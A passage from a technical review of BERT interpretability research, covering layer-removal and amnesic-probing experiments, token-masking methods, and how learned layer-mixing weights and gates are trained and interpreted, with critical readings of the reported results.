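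| RTE | 67.9 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 69.0 | 70.4 | 64.6 |
| MRPC | 88.0 | 79.4 | 80.2 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 85.8 |

Removing the top four layers lowered BERT's average score by 2.0 points and did not lower RoBERTa's. This fits the suggestion that BERT relies more on its upper layers, but MRPC accounts for over 60% of BERT's total loss. On the other six tasks, BERT lost an average of 0.9 points. MRPC and RTE have only 408 and 277 development examples, and their scores vary erratically. BERT's RTE score was 62.8 without the top two layers and 67.9 without the top four.

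Removing the bottom layers did the most damage in every model. Sajjad and colleagues conclude that the lower layers matter most for keeping performance on a task. These layers may hold information from pre-training that a few passes of fine-tuning can't replace. But the comparison is uneven, because removing the top layers leaves the remaining layers with the same starting inputs and only the new head has to adjust, while removing the bottom layers gives every remaining layer unfamiliar inputs. Three passes may not have been enough for the layers to adapt, although longer training brought no benefit in the cases they tried.

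When only two layers were removed, other choices worked better than removing the top two. Removing layers 9 and 11 did less harm than removing 11 and 12, so it seems better to keep the last layer and remove a nearby one instead. Removing layers 6 and 7 lowered BERT's performance by only 0.97 points on average, but removing these middle layers hurt XLNet much more.

Sajjad and colleagues also tried removing the layers that changed the [CLS] vector least, measured by the cosine similarity between the vectors entering and leaving each layer. In BERT these were layers 3 and 5, plus layers 8 and 9 at a looser threshold, and removing them gave poor results. In XLNet they were near the top, and removing them worked well. A layer can evidently change [CLS] very little and still be useful, perhaps because it changes the vectors of other tokens, which later layers use to update [CLS].

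Zhao and colleagues removed either the self-attention or the feed-forward parts of BERT-base, working down from the last layer and fine-tuning again each time. Removing self-attention was as harmful as removing whole layers, and more harmful than removing the feed-forward parts, although these contain about two-thirds of the parameters. This is to be expected, since [CLS] depends on self-attention for information about the words.

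### Removing one kind of information

Removing a layer takes away everything it computes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced a narrower test that removes a single property, such as part of speech, from the hidden states. If the model's predictions then get worse, this is evidence that it was using the property. The removal method, iterative nullspace projection, has four steps:

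1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Delete the directions that the probe uses. For a single direction w of length 1, each hidden state h becomes h − (h · w)w, which has no component along w.
3. Train a new probe on the altered hidden states and delete its directions too. Repeat until a new probe does at most one point better than always guessing the most common class.
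4. Pass the altered hidden states to the rest of the model and measure the change in its predictions.

Deleting many directions can damage a model regardless of what information they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. As a second control, they gave the correct value of the deleted property back to the model and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovered, the loss of that property was enough to explain the damage.

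They applied this to the hidden states that pre-trained BERT-base uses to predict words. The words were not masked, so the unaltered model predicted 94% of them correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing the most common class) | Directions deleted, out of 768 | Words predicted correctly | With random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
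| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Deleting part-of-speech information did much more harm than deleting random directions, so BERT's word predictions probably depend on it. A probe could also recover where phrases begin and end, but deleting this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the harm from deletion. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, and later hidden states may only carry the information forward.

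The result for grammatical links is much weaker evidence. The procedure deleted 738 of the 768 directions, and deleting that many at random lowered accuracy almost as much. Giving the links back to the model restored accuracy to only 73.8%, so the deletion must have removed other information as well.

More precise removal methods do less unintended damage to the model. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares methods by how well BERT predicts masked words, which the unaltered model did with 57.0% accuracy. In three tests, accuracy fell to between 13.9% and 33.3% after iterative nullspace projection, and to between 37.6% and 50.4% after LEACE, which aims to make a property unreadable to linear probes while changing the hidden states as little as possible. The random controls for LEACE lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Some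 of the damage in the original experiments therefore probably came from deleting more information than was necessary to remove the property.

These experiments concern word prediction in pre-trained BERT. The same procedure could also test a fine-tuned classifier. For example, one could remove information about negation after layer 6 of a sentiment model and measure how its predicted labels change.

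### Deleting a single direction

Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that deleting one probe's direction usually doesn't remove the information the probe was trained to detect, so a small loss of accuracy afterward doesn't show that the model can do without it. Many studies treat such a loss as evidence that the model doesn't need the information.

Deleting the direction a probe uses can leave the label in the hidden state. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers that both contain the label y, so that h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first. Deleting the probe's direction gives (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe can read the label perfectly from the second number. The model's accuracy collapses if the rest of the model also uses the first number, but doesn't change if it uses the second. Either way, the label is still there, so neither result shows whether the model could work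 without it.

Jiang therefore recommends training a new probe after each deletion. When he did this for small models trained on artificial tasks, the new probe's accuracy after one deletion was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 cases. The tasks included Parity, in which the model reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at each point whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, and Dyck, in which it reports how many brackets are open.

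Repeated deletion gave very different results. Jiang fine-tuned two pre-trained text models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, and deleted up to 256 of the 768 directions at the first layer where a probe could read the answer well. He measured the damage as

relative drop = (original accuracy − accuracy after deletion) / (original accuracy − chance)

On Parity, the relative drop was 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random directions. A drop of 0.71 would take a model from 98% accuracy on this two-class task to about 64%. Deleting only one direction had produced a relative drop of at most 0.036 for Pythia and almost none for Mamba.

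Even repeated deletion usually left some of the information in place. A new probe fell to chance before the limit was reached in only four of 16 runs on the pre-trained models, so complete removal might do more damage. The results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on Parity. On Dyck, deleting the probe's directions from Pythia caused a relative drop of 0.92, but this is harder to interpret because deleting 256 random directions also caused a drop of 0.42.

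Jiang also compared the layer where a probe was most accurate with the layer where deleting its direction did the most damage. On Dyck, these were layers 12 and 8 for Pythia-160M, and layers 24 and 20 for Mamba, which has 24 layers. The paper presents this gap as a result for every pre-trained model it covers, but the evidence comes from Dyck. On Parity, both were layer 12 for Pythia, though the damage there was too small and variable to mean much. These figures come from deleting one direction per layer, so by the paper's own argument they measure how sensitive the model is to that direction, not how much it needs the information. Nobody has yet run the full procedure at every layer of these models.

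The layer numbers are unlikely to apply to BERT. Pythia has the same depth and width as BERT-base but generates text from left to right, Mamba is not a Transformer, and counting brackets is very different from judging a film review. The argument about single directions still applies. In Matton and de Oliveira's IMDb model, about fifty numbers in the [CLS] vector each predicted the label well, so deleting one probe's direction would very probably leave the label readable.

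### When a word stops being needed

Removing words from the input can also reveal something about the layers. The simplest method searches for the smallest set of words that leaves the prediction unchanged, but the result can be misleading. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to judge whether a sequence contained more 8s than 1s. Given a sequence with more 8s, the search kept a single 8 and discarded everything else, since one 8 is also more than no 1s. Yet the network was correct over 99% of the time, so it must have counted both digits in the full sequence. De Cao and colleagues call this problem hindsight bias, because a word may turn out to be removable only after the model has used it.

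Their alternative, differentiable masking, tests how early in the network it is possible to tell that a word is unnecessary:

1. Run the text through the classifier and record its hidden states.
2. Give the hidden states up to a chosen layer to small added networks, which mark each input token as "keep" or "drop".
3. Replace the dropped tokens' embeddings with a learned neutral vector and run the classifier again.
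4. Train the added networks to drop as many tokens as possible while keeping the classifier's output within a set distance of the original.

A choice between keeping and dropping normally provides no gradient to train on, so the method makes the choices random during training, with adjustable probabilities. The added networks learn from a whole dataset and receive nothing from above the chosen layer, which prevents them from exploiting a shortcut that happens to work on one example. In the counting task, they dropped nothing when given only the embeddings. After the first layer had combined the digits with the question, they dropped everything except the 8s and 1s.

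De Cao and colleagues then applied the method to BERT-base, fine-tuned on the film-review sentences that SST-2 is drawn from. They could drop 46.3% of the input tokens without lowering the model's F1 score, although it started at only 37.9. Determiners, pronouns and punctuation were unnecessary from the start, while adjectives, nouns and strongly positive or negative words had to be kept longer.

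A second version replaced hidden states at a chosen layer instead of input tokens. The most important hidden states were those of [CLS] and the separator token, even though neither token was needed as an input. Near the top of the network, the hidden states of almost all other tokens could be replaced. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the separator helps to collect information from the sentence and still does so at layer 12.

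The SQuAD experiments used the 24-layer BERT-large. One question was where the Broncos, an American football team, practised before the Super Bowl, and the passage also named the hotel where the team stayed. The hotel became unnecessary only after 13 to 16 layers, which suggests that the model kept it as a possible answer until then. Across the dataset, the number of unnecessary hidden states rose steeply around layers 13 and 14.

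These numbers show the layer at which a word's irrelevance can first be read from the hidden states, but the classifier may stop using the word at a different layer. The added networks are trained probes, so they may work out something that the classifier never does. Dropping a token also changes the input to every layer, so the method can't show which layers had been using it.

### Deleting selected tokens from fine-tuned BERT

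In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) deleted the hidden states of particular tokens at particular layers of fine-tuned BERT. They chose the tokens by a geometric property they call magnetism. To measure a token's magnetism, they calculated the cosine similarity between its vector and every token vector in the text, then fitted a straight line that predicts each vector's length from this similarity. The token is an attracting magnet if vectors pointing in a similar direction tend to be longer, and a repelling magnet if they tend to be shorter. Its strength is R², the share of the variation in length that the line explains. This is only a correlation, so a magnet need not cause the differences in length.

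In BERT's early layers, the repelling magnets were mostly punctuation and function words such as "the". Liu and colleagues replaced strong repelling magnets with zeros at layers 1 to 3, and strong attracting magnets at layers 10 to 12. They used two BERT models, one fine-tuned on SST-2 and the other to tag parts of speech. As a control, they deleted an equal number of random tokens.

| Layer | Sentiment, random tokens deleted | Sentiment, magnets deleted | Tagging, random tokens deleted | Tagging, magnets deleted |
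|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.9% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 83.8% | 80.8% | 78.5% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 81.8% | 85.8% | 42.7% |
| 10 | 91.7% | 85.1% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 76.3% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| 12 | 90.4% | 69.6% | 92.9% | 90.2% |

The paper lists original accuracies of 94.9% for sentiment and 91.5% for tagging. These figures are probably swapped, because the tagger still scored 94.9% after the deletions at layers 10 and 11.

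Liu and colleagues conclude that early magnet tokens matter most for syntax and late ones for meaning. The early-layer results do differ greatly between the tasks, but deleting the magnets at layer 1 also lowered sentiment classification accuracy by about 30 points, roughly twice the loss from deleting random tokens. A sentiment classifier evidently depends on the early processing of these tokens too, or at least works badly when zeros replace them. Zeros are an unfamiliar input, which is why De Cao and colleagues used a learned neutral vector instead.

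The results for the late layers are less convincing. At layers 10 and 11, the tagger's accuracy was identical to four digits whether the deleted tokens were magnets or chosen at random. Deleting even a few hidden states should change some tags, so the experiment may have deleted nothing at these layers because the tagger had no strong attracting magnets there.

The sentiment result at layer 12 has a simpler explanation than that late magnets matter for meaning. The classification head receives only the [CLS] vector, so deleting any other token from the output of layer 12 can't affect the label. If the deletions were made to that output, which is where the paper measures magnetism, the whole drop in performance must come from reviews in which [CLS] was a magnet. Deleting [CLS] there would ruin the prediction on any task.

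The random control also cannot show whether magnetism itself matters at the early layers. It matches the number of deleted tokens but not their type, and most early magnets are function words or punctuation. Deleting function words that are not strong magnets would test this.

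## How layer weights are learned, and what studies have read from them

Freezing and removal experiments test one layer, or one group of layers, at a time. Learning a weight for each layer together with the classifier takes less compute, because a single training run produces a number for every layer. The meaning of these weights depends on where they are applied in the network and how training changes them.

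### The scalar mix

The usual design comes from ELMo, the two-layer recurrent model that Hewitt and Liang probed. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, fed ELMo's vectors into other language systems and let each system learn its own mixture of the layers:

z = γ Σ s_ℓ h_ℓ, with s = softmax(a)

Here h_ℓ is a token's hidden state after layer ℓ, and the sum includes the embeddings as layer 0. Each layer has one trainable raw score, a_ℓ. The softmax turns these scores into the layer-mixing weights s_ℓ. The trainable factor γ scales the whole mixture and makes training easier. For BERT-base, this design adds only 14 parameters (13 raw scores and γ).

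Peters and colleagues kept ELMo frozen while they trained the rest of the system. They sometimes normalised each layer's vectors before weighting them, because the values are distributed differently in each layer. They also sometimes added a penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss, which pulls the mixture towards a plain average of the layers. The table shows how much the mixture helped on SQuAD, on SNLI (an entailment dataset similar to MNLI) and on labelling who did what to whom.

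| ELMo layers used | SQuAD | SNLI | Semantic roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 88.1 | 81.6 |
| Last layer only | 84.7 | 89.1 | 84.1 |
| All, with a strong penalty (λ = 1) | 85.0 | 89.3 | 84.6 |
| All, with a weak penalty (λ = 0.001) | 85.2 | 89.5 | 84.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the last layer. Adding the other layers brought another 0.4 to 0.7 points, and at least half of that gain remained when the strong penalty kept the weights close to equal. So even in the study that introduced learned layer weights, using several layers mattered about as much as weighting them differently.

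### How training moves a weight

Training changes each raw score in the direction that lowers the loss. Let L be the loss, g its gradient with respect to the mixture z, and m = Σ s_j h_j the current weighted average of the layers. Raising a_ℓ slightly raises s_ℓ at a rate of s_ℓ(1 − s_ℓ) and lowers every other weight s_j at a rate of s_ℓ s_j. The mixture therefore changes at the rate

∂z/∂a_ℓ = γ [s_ℓ(1 − s_ℓ) h_ℓ − Σ_{j≠ℓ} s_ℓ s_j h_j] = γ s_ℓ (h_ℓ − m)

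and the chain rule gives

∂L/∂a_ℓ = γ s_ℓ g · (h_ℓ − m)

The term in brackets is the difference between layer ℓ's hidden state and the average of all the layers. Its dot product with g measures whether moving the mixture towards layer ℓ would raise or lower the loss. If it would lower the loss, the gradient is negative and training raises the layer's raw score.

Suppose a sentiment head reads a single number from the mixture as its evidence for "favourable", and that this number is 0, 1 and 2 in the hidden states after layers 1, 2 and 3. With γ = 1 and all raw scores at zero, each weight is 1/3 and the mixture contains 1. The head then gives "favourable" a probability of 73.1%. If the review really is favourable, the gradient of the loss with respect to this number is 0.731 − 1 = −0.269. One update with a learning rate of 1, far higher than anyone would use in practice, gives these results:

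| Layer | Number in the hidden state | Difference from the mixture | Gradient for the raw score | New raw score | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | +0.090 | −0.090 | 0.304 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.332 |
| 3 | 2 | +1 | −0.090 | +0.090 | 0.364 |

The mixture's value is now 1.06, which raises the probability of "favourable" to 74.3%. Layer 2's raw score did not change, although its hidden state alone predicts the right label. The score will start to fall in the next update, because the layer's value of 1 is now below the mixture's 1.06. A layer gains weight by being better than the current average, so a layer that predicts the right label can still lose weight.

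The gradients always sum to zero across the layers, so one layer's raw score can rise only if another's falls. Each layer's gradient is multiplied by s_ℓ, so when a layer's weight is close to zero, its raw score changes very slowly and the weight may not recover if the layer becomes useful later in training. Two layers with similar hidden states and similar weights get nearly the same gradient, which matters for interpreting the smooth weight curves described below.

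### Gates that do not compete

A sigmoid gate removes the competition between layers. Each layer gets its own gate σ(b_ℓ) between 0 and 1, and the head reads Σ σ(b_ℓ) h_ℓ. The gradient for b_ℓ is σ(b_ℓ)(1 − σ(b_ℓ)) g · h_ℓ, which contains the hidden state itself rather than its difference from an average. In the example, with every gate starting at 0.5, the raw scores of layers 2 and 3 would both rise, layer 3's twice as fast, and layer 1's would not change. The gates can all end up near 1 or all near 0. Their absolute level means little, because halving every gate and doubling the head's weights gives the same class scores.

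Other designs compute new weights for every input. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, summarise the tokens at each layer in one vector v_ℓ. They score each layer as tanh(w · v_ℓ), where w is a learned vector, and apply a softmax over the layers to get the weights. ElNokrashy, AlKhamissi and Diab (2024), in *Depth-Wise Attention (DWAtt)*, apply attention across layers instead of tokens. A token's last hidden state supplies the query, each layer has a learned key that is the same for every input, and a small network transforms each layer's hidden state into a value. The result is added to the last hidden state, so the last layer always contributes in full, whatever weight it receives. Average weights from such a model would therefore understate the last layer's share.

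### Gates that remove a layer's computation

All of these gates act on what the head reads. A pruning gate sits inside the network and scales a layer's update before the residual connection adds it. With one gate for self-attention and one for the feed-forward part, a BERT layer becomes

a = LayerNorm(x + u · Attention(x))

h = LayerNorm(a + v · FeedForward(a))

If u and v are both zero, the layer passes on its input with nothing changed except the normalisation.

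| Gate | What it scales | Do layers compete? | Effect of a value of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax mixing weight | a hidden state, in the sum that the head reads | yes | the head ignores this hidden state, but later layers still use it |
| Sigmoid mixing weight | the same | no | the same |
| Pruning gate | a layer's update | only if there is a limit on the model's size | the layer's computation is gone for every later layer |

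The last two rows differ in what a zero does to a layer. In the invented four-layer classifier, a mixture with all its weight on layer 4 gives layers 1 and 2 a weight of zero, but both still run and the label depends on them. Pruning gates of zero on the same two layers would destroy the classifier. The last layer is an exception because no later layer uses its output, so a mixing weight of zero means it has no influence on the label. The same is true of a block of layers at the top. If layers 9 to 12 of a 12-layer model all have a mixing weight of zero, the model works as if it ended at layer 8.

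Xia, Zhong and Chen (2022), in *Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models*, trained pruning gates on BERT-base. They fine-tuned the model on a task and then continued training with gates on each layer's self-attention and feed-forward parts, and also on single attention heads and single dimensions. During this stage:

1. The gates take values between 0 and 1, drawn from a distribution that makes exact zeros and ones common.
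2. An extra term in the loss pushes the number of surviving parameters towards a target, which rises gradually until 60% to 95% of the parameters have to go.
3. The shrinking model also learns to reproduce the predictions and hidden states of the full one.
4. At the end, gates below a threshold become zero, and the parts they control disappear.

The model scored 84.9 on MNLI with 26 million of its 85 million non-embedding parameters left, compared with 84.8 with all of them. With 4.4 million left, it scored 80.6. At a similar size, its SST-2 score fell only from 93.1 to 90.6, but its CoLA score fell from 61.2 to 35.6.

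These gates test whether a model can do without a part, so they are closer to the removal experiments than mixing weights are. But as in the experiments of Sajjad and colleagues, the model had time to adjust. The number of gates that must close also depends on the target. Removing about 70% of the parameters didn't lower the MNLI score, so many different selections might have worked equally well, and a closed gate doesn't prove that the part behind it was useless in the original classifier.

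The choice of gates also affects the result. Closing all twelve head gates in a layer is equivalent to removing its self-attention, but Xia and colleagues observed that this rarely happens, so they added a separate gate for the layer's self-attention as a whole. Someone who used only head gates might have concluded that every layer was necessary. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) uses a more restrictive gate that controls, for each input, whether to bypass a block of layers centred on the middle of the network. It therefore can't skip the last layer and keep the ones just below it.

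Laitenberger and colleagues (2026), in *What Layers When*, added gates of this kind to pre-trained text-generating models and used them to decide which tokens could skip a layer. On long reasoning tasks, this saved up to 15% of the computation and kept over 90% of the original accuracy. In the smallest model for which the paper reports average gate values by type of word, the attention gates had by far their highest values in layer 1 and their lowest in layer 14, with another high stretch from layers 7 to 10. The feed-forward gates were high in almost every layer. In Phang and colleagues' work on RoBERTa, layer 1 was also the most harmful layer to skip. But the gated models predict the next word rather than classify reviews, so their gate values are weak evidence of which layers a BERT classifier needs.

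### The order of linguistic tasks in BERT-large

The best-known interpretation of layer-mixing weights is in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019). Tenney and colleagues asked whether BERT's layers follow the order of older language systems, which labelled parts of speech first, then parsed the sentence, and only later worked out what its words refer to. They used the eight probing tasks that Merchant and colleagues later applied to fine-tuned models. They froze the encoder so that training could not change its representations to suit the probe. Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, combined across all the layers by a scalar mix, and learned the mixing weights along with its own parameters.

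They summarised each task's weights with a centre of gravity, the average layer number weighted by s:

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ s_ℓ

A high centre of gravity is supposed to mean that the information for the task is in higher layers, but very different sets of weights can give the same value. In BERT-large, which has 24 layers plus the embeddings, a centre of gravity of 12 could mean that all the weight is on layer 12, that half is on layer 2 and half on layer 22, or that every layer has the same weight. Tenney and colleagues therefore also reported how far each set of weights was from uniform, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

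Their second measure, cumulative scoring, doesn't rely on the values of the weights. They trained a series of probes, the first with access only to the embeddings, the next to the embeddings and layer 1, and so on up to layer 24. The gain from layer ℓ is

Δ_ℓ = score with layers 0 to ℓ − score with layers 0 to ℓ − 1

and the expected layer is Σ ℓ Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ, with both sums starting at layer 1. If a probe scored 60 with the embeddings alone and 80, 88 and 90 as three layers were added, the gains would be 20, 8 and 2, and the expected layer would be (20 + 16 + 6)/30 = 1.4. The mixing weights come from the training data, whereas the cumulative scores come from separate evaluation data.

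Both measures put the tasks in much the same order: parts of speech, then phrases, grammatical links, semantic roles, and coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing). The weights for grammatical tasks were concentrated on a few layers. For relations between entities and for properties of a participant in an event, the weights were close to uniform, so the centre of gravity is almost uninformative for those two tasks. Named entities fitted the order only loosely. Many needed just layer 1, the rest improved slowly over the remaining layers, and the weights were only slightly higher towards the top layers. The order was roughly the same in BERT-base, with each task at a similar relative depth.

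The measures were much less consistent about where in the network each task is handled. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can label from shallow clues. They also noticed that the largest weights tended to fall on, or just after, the highest layers that still improved the score. Later hidden states keep most of the information computed by earlier layers, so a probe with access to every layer does best to read from the point where that information is complete. A large weight on layer 15 is therefore compatible with layers 1 to 7 having computed most of what the task needs.

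The order is also an average, and individual sentences can depart from it. Tenney and colleagues traced the probes' predictions through the layers of BERT-base for single sentences, including one about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs". The probes first labelled "toronto" as a place, then changed the label to an organisation (the team) after labelling it as the thing being "smoked". The higher-level label, for the word's role in the sentence, therefore came before the final label for the type of name.

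Tenney and colleagues call their work exploratory and warn that finding a pattern with a probe doesn't show how the model uses it. They studied only pre-trained BERT, and unlike sentiment classification, none of their eight tasks assigns a single label to a whole text. A later reanalysis, covered in the next section, casts doubt on the order itself.

### Dutch and multilingual BERT

In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) repeated the approach on two frozen 12-layer models: the Dutch model BERTje, and multilingual BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They probed both with Dutch text for parts of speech, grammatical links, named entities and coreference. For two of these tasks they used both a Wikipedia dataset and a news dataset, which made it possible to check whether the weights were stable.

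For the same task and model, the two datasets gave nearly the same curve of layer weights. The weights generally peaked somewhere between layers 5 and 9 and fell towards the top. They always peaked earlier in multilingual BERT than in BERTje. On most tasks, the embeddings also had less weight in multilingual BERT, perhaps because its languages share word pieces whose meaning depends on the language. The tasks followed roughly the order that Tenney and colleagues had found.

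De Vries and colleagues attribute the fall near the top to pre-training. They argue that because the final hidden states have to be turned back into specific words, the last layers lose some of the generalisations formed in the middle ones. Their cumulative scores support this, since accuracy mostly stopped improving in the last layers and sometimes dropped slightly. Zhao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues suspected the same specialisation in English BERT for other reasons. If fine-tuning replaces this specialisation, layer weights learned on a frozen model are a poor guide to the top layers of a fine-tuned one.

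The weights also formed smooth curves, although the probe had no information about the order of the layers. De Vries and colleagues take this as a sign that the models gradually add and remove useful information. A simpler explanation may be that neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their raw scores in the scalar mix get similar gradient updates and stay close together. The curve would then be smooth even if one middle layer did all the useful computation and its neighbours only passed the result on.

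On some tasks, favoring certain layers makes very little difference to accuracy. Named-entity scores ranged only from 97.9% to 99.1%, so the choice of layers can't have changed them by much more than a percentage point. The choice could have mattered more for coreference, where scores ranged from 63.0% to 72.9%.

De Vries and colleagues also compared word classes within part-of-speech tagging. For 85% of the words in one test set, all 26 single-layer probes (13 per model) chose the right part of speech. Among the remaining 1,720 words, small closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, became easier to identify up to about layer 6 and then stayed level. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers, while verbs kept getting easier for more layers than nouns did. A single set of weights for part-of-speech tagging therefore averages over different patterns for different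 word classes. They recommend combining layers when the encoder is frozen, but prefer ordinary fine-tuning.

### Whether a mixture classifies better

If different layers held different parts of the evidence for a label, a classification head that used several layers should beat one that used only the last. Sun et al. and Araci found no such gain in fine-tuned BERT, and Mohr et al. found no consistent gain in sentence encoders. Studies that report gains mostly used frozen encoders or very little data.

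ElNokrashy and colleagues tested depth-wise attention on the 24-layer RoBERTa-large, training it to label named entities with between 8 and 128 examples per class. They compared it with a simpler method that multiplies each layer's hidden state by its own matrix and adds the results, and with a baseline that puts two new Transformer layers on top of the last one. All three add about 25 million parameters. With the encoder frozen and 128 examples per class, the simpler method beat the baseline by 3.7 F1 points, and depth-wise attention beat it by 5.3. With 8 examples per class, the simpler method was clearly the best of the three. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, the three methods gave similar results, all better than any frozen version.

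So access to lower layers helps when the encoder is frozen. If the encoder is fine-tuned, it can apparently learn to carry the same information up to the last layer. ElNokrashy and colleagues suggest that access to lower layers helps more with labelling single words than with tasks that need information from across a text, which would make sentence classification a less promising case.

*MaxPoolBERT* (Behrendt, Wagner and Harmeling, 2025) fine-tunes all of BERT-base for classification. The first variant takes the [CLS] vectors from the last three layers and keeps the largest value in each of the 768 dimensions, a fixed rule with no learned layer weights. The second adds one more round of attention, in which [CLS] reads all the tokens of the last layer. The third takes the maximum over three layers for every token, then applies the extra attention. The scores are averages over three runs.

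| Task | Last-layer [CLS] | Maximum over three layers | Extra attention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.55 | 92.62 | 92.32 | 92.74 |
| MNLI | 84.27 | 84.22 | 84.37 | 83.82 |
| QNLI | 90.96 | 91.15 | 90.49 | 90.73 |
| CoLA | 53.59 | 55.32 | 55.88 | 55.35 |
| MRPC (accuracy) | 82.43 | 83.66 | 83.38 | 85.95 |
| RTE | 63.42 | 63.06 | 64.98 | 66.06 |
| WNLI | 49.77 | 50.23 | 55.40 | 55.40 |
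| Average over all GLUE scores | 79.63 | 80.02 | 80.70 | 80.88 |

Reading three layers instead of one raised the average by 0.39 points, mostly through gains on CoLA and MRPC. CoLA scores had a standard deviation of 6.3 points across runs of the standard model, so the 1.7-point gain there could easily be chance. SST-2 and MNLI hardly changed. Extra attention over the tokens helped more than extra layers did, consistent with the finding in *ACL* that exit heads improve when they can read tokens other than [CLS].

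About three-quarters of the combined method's 1.25-point gain comes from MRPC, which counts twice in the average, and WNLI. WNLI has two classes and 634 training examples, and every variant scored close to chance on it. Behrendt and colleagues also varied the number of layers in the combined method. With only one layer, it should be the same model as the one with extra attention alone, but it scored 63.2 on RTE, against 65.0 for extra attention alone in the main results. Since two apparently identical models differed by 1.8 points, the combined method's gain of about one point on RTE over extra attention alone is weak evidence that the additional layers helped.

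Meyoyan and Del Corro tested learned layer weights on sentiment, but with a frozen text-generating model, Llama-3.2-3B. They aimed to classify a prompt from the hidden states the model already computes while generating a reply. The simplest of their three probes takes the average or maximum over tokens and layers. The second uses the tanh gate described above, and the third uses self-attention and has up to 35 million parameters.

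| Readout from frozen Llama-3.2-3B | IMDb | SST-2 | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed average or maximum | 94.07% | 92.29% | 69.18% |
| Learned gate | 95.05% | 94.42% | 84.58% |
| Self-attention | 95.15% | 95.39% | 87.68% |
| One selected layer, with the layers above removed | 95.79% | 95.94% | 82.20% |

Learned weights clearly beat a fixed average, especially on Emotion, a dataset with several classes. But the gate weights tokens as well as layers, so the gain may have come from weighting tokens better. The effect of mixing layers can't be isolated because no version uses only the last layer in the same way. The last row comes from earlier work that picked the best layer for each task. On both sentiment datasets, that single layer did slightly better than any mixture.

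### Weights that change with the input

Meyoyan and Del Corro also plotted the gate's layer weights on ToxicChat, a collection of prompts labelled as toxic or harmless. For prompts that the probe correctly classified as toxic, the weight was spread over layers 17 to 28. For harmless prompts, most of it was on layers 27 and 28, with some on the embeddings. On SST-2, the pattern for positive sentences was similar to that for toxic prompts, while the weight for negative sentences was on the embeddings and layer 28. They conclude that the evidence is distributed over the network's depth, because no layer dominated in all the groups.

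The formula for the gate makes part of that result unavoidable. The tanh function keeps every raw score between −1 and 1, so the largest weight can be at most e² ≈ 7.4 times the smallest. With 29 hidden states to choose from, a single layer can never receive more than

e / (e + 28/e) ≈ 0.21

or 21% of the weight. Even if layer 20 alone held all the useful information, the plot would show weight spread over many layers.

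The difference between the classes is harder to dismiss, but it has more than one possible explanation. Meyoyan and Del Corro suggest that toxic and harmless prompts are easiest to separate at different depths. The gate may also be doing some of the classifying. Its raw score is a linear probe of each layer's vector, so it can respond to the label directly, and it can send the head different vectors by weighting different layers for each class. Misclassified prompts fit this second explanation, since their weights resembled those of the class the probe predicted rather than the true class. If the gate is helping to classify, the pattern would reflect the probe's answer as much as the location of the evidence.

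### Gate values in fine-tuned BERT

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained layer gates inside a fine-tuned BERT classifier, published their values from repeated runs, and tested whether the favoured layers matter. Tenney and colleagues and de Vries and colleagues learned their weights on frozen encoders, for tasks about grammar and reference. Meyoyan and Del Corro learned theirs on a frozen model of a different kind. None of these studies shows whether learned gates would reveal specialised upper layers in a fine-tuned sentiment model.

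Fine-tuning would also change how the weights develop. In a frozen encoder, the hidden states stay fixed and only the mixture adapts to them. In a fine-tuned encoder, each layer's output receives a gradient directly from the head, scaled by γ s_ℓ, in addition to the gradient that arrives through the layers above. A layer that starts with a larger weight therefore gets more direct training to make the label readable, which can raise its weight further.

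Small learning rates, by contrast, can keep the weights almost equal. Behrendt and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.00002, batches of 32 and four passes over the data, or about 8,400 updates on SST-2. Adam, the usual optimiser, rarely changes a parameter by much more than the learning rate in one update. If the rate falls steadily to zero, a raw score can move by only about 0.08 over the whole run. If twelve layers start with equal weights of 8.3%, the most favoured layer would end with less than 10%, whatever the layers contain. A developer who wants visibly different weights has to train them at a higher rate than the encoder, and the size of the differences then depends partly on the rate chosen.

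## Why a large weight need not mean an important layer

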